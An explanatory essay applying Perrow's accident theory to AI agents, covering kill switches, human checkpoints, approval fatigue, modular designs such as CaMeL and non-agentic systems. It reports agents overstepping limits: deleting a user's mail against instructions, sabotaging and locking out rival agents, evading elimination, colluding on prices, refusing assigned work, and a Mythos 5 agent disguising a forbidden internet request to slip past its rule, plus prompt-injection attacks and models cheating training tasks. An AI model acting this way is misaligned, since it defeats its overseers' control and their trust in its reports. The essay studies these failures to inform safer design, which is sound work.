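The Senate has already blocked a different bill, which would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance it in September, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected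 no AI legislation to advance.

### Is it safe to stop halfway?

Paul objected to a broad kill switch mandate by asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyzes prescriptions. His question also raises a technical problem, because a halt is safe only if the system is safe in the state where it stops. In Perrow's terms, the process must be able to wait. An exchange can suspend trading because the shares will still be there in fifteen minutes, but an airliner cannot stop in the air.

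An agent can pause between any two actions, but it may not be safe to leave its work unfinished. If it stops after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, the halt causes a loss. Database designers solved a version of this problem decades ago with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which would bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. This works for systems that the owner controls, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read.

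Shutting down a whole model is harder because it would disrupt many customers at once. If hospitals, banks and software companies use the same model, it is a common-mode connection between them. The kill switch bill accounts for this by directing the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider making companies able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

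An earlier version is a good substitute only if it can do the work and does not share the fault. During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff tried going back to the earlier version by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses. The staff were diagnosing the fault while the system was still sending orders, and the firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Disconnecting first would have left some customers' orders unfilled but cost the firm a small fraction as much.

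## Human checkpoints

At a checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person approves the next step. That person decides at the time, whereas limits and halts follow rules that somebody set in advance. Many coding agents, for example, ask before they run a command or change a file, and don't go ahead if nobody answers.

A person who watches an agent and can interrupt it has a harder job, because the agent carries on unless the person acts in time. A person who reviews the work afterwards can only repair any damage. Many people combine these methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 69 percent interrupt or redirect agents during the work and 52 percent check the result at the end.

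Like a halt, a checkpoint works only if software outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### The case for a pause

Bianchi and colleagues imagined a self-driving car connected to a language model with access to the brakes and steering. They suggested a screen where the user confirms each operation, which they said would reduce coupling. In Perrow's terms, the screen adds slack, because a mistake by the language model no longer goes straight to the brakes. It would work better for a change of route than for an emergency stop, when nobody has time to read a screen.

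A checkpoint does less to address complexity, because the parts can still interact in unplanned ways. However, a clear request may show the user an interaction that would otherwise stay hidden.

Maas called human bottlenecks, such as the courts in his sentencing example, a "relatively effective fail-safe" where decisions are slow and their effects can be reversed. People already make the final decision in such cases, so the pause adds almost no delay. But an owner most needs a fail-safe when an act can't be undone, and then at least one of these conditions is missing.

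He also had three objections to relying on a person's approval. One was that a supervisor may be too slow to stop an error. A checkpoint avoids this by making the system wait, but then the system is only as fast as the person. Reviewing each of Knight Capital's 4 million unwanted trades for 30 seconds would have taken one person almost four years without a break. Owners who compete on speed are unlikely to accept such delays.

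Another objection was that the person at the checkpoint may be there mainly to take the blame. Maas borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compared such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, warns that legal duties to oversee AI could make the human a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. Perrow had written in *Accidents, Normal* that if accident investigators can blame the operators, the company needs only new or better-trained operators and can leave the system as it is. A company may therefore have reason to keep a checkpoint even if it prevents few accidents.

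The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, had a human checkpoint. Its operator had to confirm the machine's actions, and people took this as a guarantee of safety, according to *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times. Software flaws still led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. The operators could not see these flaws, so their confirmation did not protect against them.

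### Automation bias

Maas's remaining objection was automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them. His example was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators were supposed to decide, but they trusted the system and authorized incorrect requests out of habit.

Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but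 their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, which means most of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was.

Explaining an AI's advice may not protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. People may also defer to advice whether or not they think it comes from an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants' judgments worse under either label.

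Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of observations.

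These results conflict less than they appear to, because the radiologists' low scores cover only the cases in which the AI was wrong, while the pathology figures cover all cases, including the many in which it was right. A checkpoint is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, so the radiologists' scores are the better guide to how well a checkpoint will work. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway. People who approve an agent's actions rarely form their own judgment first.

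### How people answer permission prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe.

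Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. About 17 percent rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

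The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an AI classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But even if real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

People seem to overestimate their own attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that using an agent to save time made little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

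Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show the code inside it, so the user has only what Perrow called indirect information.

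Approval prompts work better when they are few and plainly worded. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the excessive ones, or about two thirds if we exclude a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed. But about a third of the participants let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

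Another group in the experiment could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "never" or "ask", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer excessive actions overall than the people who were asked about each action.

Experienced users tend to replace checkpoints with monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy more than a loss of interest.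 However, interrupting an agent does little good after it has sent a message or deleted the only copy of a file.

Specialists can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning. Before Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, in April 2026, automated monitors flagged tasks that were broken or that a model could complete by cheating. A person then decided whether each flag was right. The flags began to arrive faster than staff could review them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its models' later misbehavior. It has not published how often the reviewers were wrong, so nobody outside the company can compare their error rate with that of the testers.

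### Capacity

The cost of checkpoints is easy to estimate:

hours of review = requests × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If a company's agents make 50,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Thirty seconds is enough to read a command, but not to examine a script that the command will run. At five minutes per request, the company would need 521 shifts a day.

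More requests can also make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With *C* = 25, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 60 percent by the 45th request. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions reduced this to 42 percent, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

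This result follows from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, which do not come from measurements of real people. Anthropic's testers did become less attentive, as Turan assumes, but they caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even at the start. Fewer prompts would therefore help but would not make the testers reliable.

The obvious way to save time is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone or could do great harm. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and Claude judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. At that rate, only 400 of the 50,000 requests would need approval, which would take 3.3 hours at 30 seconds each. Four full-time reviewers could spend almost five minutes on each.

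The share of irreversible actions will be higher for some companies. About half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of their work. An agent that makes payments or writes to customers routinely takes actions that can't be undone. Some reversible actions should also require human approval, because an agent can cause a costly outage before anyone restores the service.

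### Sorting the acts

This approach works only if the acts are sorted correctly. Yan separately tested an AI classifier that reads a tool's description and decides whether the tool can, for example, spend money or delete something. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the classifier missed 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 percent of those it should have let through. Sending the cases it was unsure about to a person changed these figures to 11 and 7 percent. The table applies those rates to the company's 50,000 acts, assuming that 400 are irreversible and that each review takes 30 seconds.

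| Who sees what | Requests a day | Hours of review | Irreversible acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees every act | 50,000 | 417 | 0 |
| A person sees only irreversible acts, perfectly sorted | 400 | 3.3 | 0 |
| A classifier sorts the acts | 2,328 | 19.4 | 56 |
| The same, with unsure cases sent to a person | 3,828 | 31.9 | 44 |

These figures are rough because Yan measured errors on a deliberately difficult set of tools, not on individual acts. But they show how false alarms build up when most acts are harmless. In the third row, 1,984 of the 2,328 requests are unnecessary, so reviewers would soon get used to approving. Sending the unsure cases to a person catches 12 more irreversible acts a day but adds nearly 1,500 false alarms.

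Even this imperfect sorting is probably better than asking about everything. If reviewers who see every act catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewers who see only the sorted requests will do better if they catch 16 percent of the dangerous acts they are shown. Participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve each action caught far more than that, though they had only 18 requests each.

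A classifier also has to determine what the user has agreed to. Somebody who asks an agent to tidy up their work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's coding agent can read files freely, and it can edit files within a project because the user can undo the edits. An AI classifier judges most other actions. Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

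People disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a company still has to choose how cautious its rules should be.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer list and to email a supplier could leak the list by reading it and then emailing it to the supplier. A checkpoint that considers each action separately would approve both.

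Approving a whole plan gives people more context. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of these rejections probably concern taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they suggest that people are at least reading the plans. But the agent may depart from the plan after approval unless software restricts it to the steps in the plan.

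### Central or local control

Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need central control, with people at the top making the decisions and everyone else carrying them out immediately, because only those at the top can see the state of the whole. He thought that complex systems need local control, because the operators closest to the trouble are best placed to understand it and must be free to act on their own judgment. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, which he thought were difficult and perhaps impossible to combine.

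*Accidents, Normal* argues that risky systems usually have too much central control because designers and managers prefer it. It offers no clear solution to the dilemma apart from a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

A checkpoint resembles central control, since the agent has to refer its decision to somebody with more authority. But the knowledge behind the decision depends on who that person is. A developer who set the task has the local knowledge to tell that deleting a certain folder was never part of the job, but may see only one agent. A note that an agent leaves on a shared service can look harmless to that agent's supervisor, and only somebody who sees many such notes will realize that the agents are working together. A central review team could see this, but it would have to judge thousands of requests from projects it does not know.

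Many existing checkpoints provide neither kind of control. The approver sees one command at a time, so they lack an overview, and they often have not followed the work closely enough to have local knowledge.

Pausing an agent can ease Perrow's dilemma. He thought tightly coupled systems need central control because they leave no time for discussion. While an agent is paused, someone who knows the task can investigate its request and consult colleagues. This works only if the process can wait and there are few enough requests for people to take each one seriously.

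A company can also divide the checks between software and people. Some rules should apply to every agent, such as a ban on sending passwords to outside addresses, and software can enforce these without human approval. People can then concentrate on actions whose safety depends on the task. The coding agent from the earlier example could work freely in its sandbox, and the developer who set the task could approve the changes before they go live. Somebody else would still have to watch for problems that involve several agents.

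## Modular designs

Designers can divide a system into separate units so that a mistake in one has little effect on the others. The economist Herbert Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their parts interact strongly within each unit, while interactions between units are few and weak.

Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room becomes uniform within hours, but the differences between rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and responds only to the overall temperature of the other rooms in the long run.

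In Perrow's terms, having few links between units reduces complexity, and weak links loosen coupling. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could interact. If designers group the parts into ten modules of ten and allow one link between each pair of modules, that leaves 450 possible interactions inside the modules and 45 between them, a tenth of the original number. People can realistically monitor the 45 links between modules.

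Modules also limit how much work a failure destroys. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fell apart whenever somebody interrupted him, while Hora built stable subassemblies of about ten parts. With a 1 percent chance of interruption at each part, Hora completes a subassembly in 90 percent of attempts (0.99<sup>10</sup>), while Tempus completes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

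### Where the boundaries lie

A modular deployment uses separate models with monitored links between them. For example, one model could write code and another could test it, while ordinary software passes files between them and records each transfer. A modular architecture has separable parts within a single model, so engineers can test, replace or remove one part without rebuilding the rest.

Mixture-of-experts models usually aren't modular in the sense that matters for safety. Each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that saves computing power by sending each fragment of text to only a few of them. In Mixtral, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, the router chooses two of eight experts in each layer. Mixtral's developers looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern, so an engineer could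 not remove the model's knowledge of biology by removing an expert. FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to being modular because data owners can train experts separately and withdraw them later.

Boundaries between modules can help engineers trace a failure even if they don't prevent it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe Pandora, an image captioning system with an object detector, a language model and a component that ranks captions. Pandora can predict failures that arise when small errors in these three parts add up.

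### Services and temporary modules

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most ambitious proposal for modular deployment in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggested that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. It would be comprehensive because one of the services would be to develop new ones.

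Drexler argued that researchers were already automating AI development one task at a time. If they continued, the resulting services could eventually do together everything people expected of a general artificial intelligence, without any single agent pursuing goals across all of them. Each service could do only a limited amount, which reduces the potential for catastrophe. The system's complexity would depend on how the services were linked, and a comprehensive set might need thousands of links.

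Developers often split work among several agents, but they usually run all of them on the same general-purpose model instead of using narrow systems. Each agent's abilities therefore extend far beyond its bounded task.

Another proposal, from an essay that applies Perrow's theory directly to AI, is to use small, specialized modules that a system assembles just before a task and takes apart afterwards. The essay compares this to just-in-time production, in which a factory receives parts only when it needs them. Modules that spend less time together have fewer chances to interact unexpectedly, and a model that developers regularly reset has less time to carry out a long plan of its own.

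Resets have had some success. In 2023, Microsoft limited each session with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges after long conversations led the chatbot to threaten and manipulate users. But a reset erases only what the model itself retains. An agent that can leave notes elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, could pass a plan to its successor.

There is less evidence for temporary modules. The essay cites researchers who extracted parts of an image classifier that each recognized one category of picture. The parts usually matched or exceeded the original model on their own category, though performance sometimes fell when the researchers combined many of them. The classifier sorted small pictures into ten categories, a task much easier to divide than writing software or answering a lawyer's questions. The essay acknowledges that dependencies within a language model may make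 clean separation difficult, that frequent retraining is expensive, and that modularity does not solve alignment.

The comparison with just-in-time production also weakens part of the argument, because a factory without stocks is more tightly coupled, like a chemical plant without its storage tank. A system that chooses its modules for each task can also create untested combinations, which adds complexity.

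The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that developers might train a model to misbehave in limited ways so that it forms a distinct module for the misbehavior, which they could then remove. This would work only if the misbehavior stayed in that module and the model did not relearn it elsewhere.

### Keeping data away from the plan

CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is a more practical example of modular deployment. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), they address attacks in which somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. An ordinary agent reads its user's request and the outside text with the same model, so text from a stranger can change what the agent does next. CaMeL separates these jobs:

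| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request | Write a short program for the task |
| Reading model | Outside text, such as an email | Extract information in a fixed format, without using tools |
| Interpreter | The program and the data, labeled by source | Run the program and check each action against the rules |

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name, opens the document and sends it. The planning model never reads the notes, so an instruction hidden in them cannot add a step to the program.

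The interpreter then runs the program. It gives the notes to the reading model, which returns an address and a file name. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the reading model will return the wrong one, even though the plan is unchanged. To guard against this, the interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it. Before sending the document, it checks that the recipient is allowed to see it. The attacker isn't, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

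The interpreter is ordinary software that enforces fixed rules, so its protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defense. It also processed almost three times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

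The proof covers only what the rules cover, so an attacker can still put false information in the notes, and the reading model may repeat it in a summary. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the user will face the frequent requests that make people careless. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. For example, if a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the planning model cannot write the program without knowing what the email says.

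CaMeL makes the agent simpler because outside text can influence its actions in fewer ways. But the agent loses some ability to improvise, which Perrow counted as a feature of loose coupling. The design also assumes that the planning model is trying to do what the user wants. It defends against instructions planted by outsiders, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any such instructions.

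### Interactions between agents

Williams and Yampolskiy read Perrow as saying that decentralization loosens coupling but increases complexity. More units can mean more interactions, which tests of individual units may miss. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety emerges from how components interact, so an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

Several experiments with groups of agents support this view. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None knew at first about the others. All the models tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own code. Each instruction was harmless by itself, and the conflict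 arose only because the agents were working on the same software.

The newest model in the experiment, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Better models may therefore reduce this problem, but Anthropic found that prosocial behavior did not simply increase with ability. Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. The problem also predates language models. Williams and Yampolskiy mention Wikipedia bots that kept making competing edits on behalf of people who disagreed.

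*Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two similar cases from Anthropic's own work, both included in the company's August 2026 risk report. In one, staff gave several Mythos 5 agents mathematics problems to work on independently, but accidentally let them share files, tools and a request limit. The agents began to eliminate others that were using these resources, while trying to avoid elimination themselves. Anthropic did not explain how they did this. The shared resources were a common-mode connection that led the agents to compete even though their tasks were separate.

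In the other case, agents were looking for training data that might misalign a model and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. Other agents followed its example, and the group refused to continue. A supervisor noticed three days later, when the work was behind schedule. Many people would sympathize with the refusal, but Anthropic was concerned about how it had spread, since a harmful idea could spread the same way.

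Removing such a channel does not always stop agents from influencing one another. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product in a simulated market. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Simon's definition counts interactions even if the designer did not plan them, so this market was less decomposable than its design would suggest.

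Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another test, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity, and each repeatedly asked the system to accept its own jobs. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would not have caused much trouble, but together they overwhelmed the system.

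Groups can be more capable than their members too, so tests of a single agent may understate catastrophic potential. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI's agents became more capable by using exploits that others had shared. The international experts' ten principles for managing agents include multi-agent stability. The experts also want testers to attack groups of agents working together, as well as individual agents.

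### A thousand agents and one proof

Large groups of AI agents can work well when the task divides cleanly into parts. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents took 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a purpose-built platform. The larger team had neither, but it started with 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project.

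Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. Its only connection was to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. One agent led the project and the other 999 were helpers. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

Giving each agent a separate sandbox on its own machine also removed a common-mode connection, since the agents could no longer exhaust one another's resources. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

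Even with the gateway, the agents were not independent. Any of the thousand agents could influence any other through its notes in the shared database, so 499,500 pairs could interact. The gateway replaced many possible direct links with one route that Anthropic could monitor. This made the interactions more visible, but it also made the gateway and the database common-mode connections for the whole team.

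Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because few other kinds of work have such exact boundaries between parts or such a reliable check on what passes between them. The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Once an agent has proved a statement, others can rely on it without knowing how the proof works, and an error in one proof cannot spread unnoticed to another. Like Hora's subassemblies, proved statements remain sound if work elsewhere fails.

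Software development is a less favorable case. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The older models produced hundreds of conflicting changes, most of which never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. They made the project more modular without being told to, but the game was still bad. Sonnet 5 shared files and combined its changes successfully, but its games were no better. Dividing the work reduced conflicts, but somebody still had to judge whether the parts made a good game.

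### General models or narrow ones?

The agents in these experiments were all general-purpose models. An assembly of narrow models would be safer in one respect, because a model that can only translate cannot break into a computer, whatever it is connected to. Using permissions to restrict a general-purpose model to translation gives weaker protection, because the model still has all its other abilities if the restriction fails.

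Narrow models remain the best choice for some well-defined problems. Chess engines play far better than general language models, and biologists use specialized systems to predict the shapes of proteins. But specialization has often been a disadvantage in work that depends on language and broad knowledge. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that GPT-4, a general model, scored 90.2 percent on a set of medical exam questions when given carefully designed prompts. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 percent. Because Med-PaLM 2 was itself built on a general model, this result is only indirect evidence about systems assembled from truly narrow models.

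Dividing information among models can lead to worse decisions even when each model is general. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent. The researchers designed the task to mislead groups, so these figures overstate how much accuracy is usually lost. But any system that limits communication between its models risks keeping important information from the model that needs it.

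Modularity therefore reduces performance least where each unit needs little information from the others, as in a formal proof or a search for flaws in separate programs. Anthropic ran such a search with 45 agents that shared a forum and with agents that worked alone. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the parts of the programs that both searched, they found similar numbers of flaws per unit of text processed. A company could therefore run such agents separately with little loss of efficiency, although the two methods found mostly different flaws.

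An assembly of narrow models would probably do worse than a general model at a task such as customer service, where one conversation can involve a delivery, a refund and a legal complaint. Competition will then favor the general model unless customers or regulators value the safer design enough. The same pressure led power companies to choose large, efficient reactors.

### Making a model's workings visible

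Dividing the software around a general model does not reduce the complexity inside the model. Simplification can also mean making interactions visible, and researchers have learned to interpret some of a model's internal activity. Neurons, the basic units of a neural network, each combine many inputs into one output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often learn little from the activity of a single neuron.

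Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic worked around this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained a second network to translate the activity of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, into millions of units called features. Many features each corresponded to one recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature influenced its behavior.

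Features let engineers see part of what happens inside a model, but they do not make the model modular. Templeton and colleagues also found only a small share of the concepts the model had learned. More importantly, complexity in Perrow's sense is about how parts interact. The operators at Three Mile Island knew what each valve was for, but they couldn't see how the failures had combined. Similarly, engineers could know what many features represent without knowing how thousands of them together lead an agent to ignore a restriction.

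Even partial visibility can be useful. IT之家 describes another case from Anthropic's risk report, in which a Mythos 5 agent had to collect data from a web page although its rules barred it from the internet. When its first attempt was blocked, the agent tried again with a disguised request, which it called a harmless connection test in its written reasoning. Anthropic decoded the model's internal activity and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the rule. Staff who read only the written reasoning could have mistaken the attempt for a routine check.

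A tool that explains a model can also be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island, and that a misleading explanation can be worse than a plain report of failure. Before engineers rely on such a tool to decide whether an agent may continue, they need to know how often its explanations are wrong, especially in the rare cases where the agent is doing something dangerous.

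## Non-agentic designs

Modules can limit how far an agent's mistakes spread, but each agent can still act. Designers could instead build AI systems that only supply information and leave people to act on it.

Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three properties. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing but can only move pieces. Pursuing a goal also takes persistence, because a system that retains nothing between questions cannot follow a long plan. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such accidents. They propose restricting both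 affordances and goals in case one restriction fails.

A tool AI finds the option that would best meet the user's criterion and displays it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The software scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. An oracle only answers questions, but it might still have goals and choose its answers to further them. A predictor with no goals of its own only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

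All three designs put a person between the model and the world. This loosens coupling, because nothing happens until the person acts. It also reduces complexity somewhat, because results no longer lead straight to further actions. The system then belongs with universities on Perrow's chart, like any model that only answers questions. A tool or an oracle can still be as hard to understand as an agent's model. A predictor could also be simpler inside, if its designers manage to keep out goals that might interfere with its answers.

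### Levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels between a model that only produces text and one that controls everything it does:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
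| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The researchers work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They reviewed research and product descriptions, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give AI systems more control. Some benefits, such as efficiency, also grow, but the researchers found no clear benefit in the highest level of autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous systems. They sorted risks by type but didn't measure how often accidents happen, so their review is better evidence that risk grows with autonomy than it is for any particular cutoff.

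The cutoff is also unclear. The table classes any model that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would rule out the coding agents that many programmers now use. In the text, Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which would permit a coding agent in a closed sandbox. This narrower objection fits Perrow's theory better because it depends on what the code can reach, but it also requires the constraints to hold, and OpenAI's constraints did not hold.

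Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and found the error. The staff could catch it because they had other sources of information, and a person who has only a model's answer is a much weaker safeguard.

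### The Scientist AI proposal

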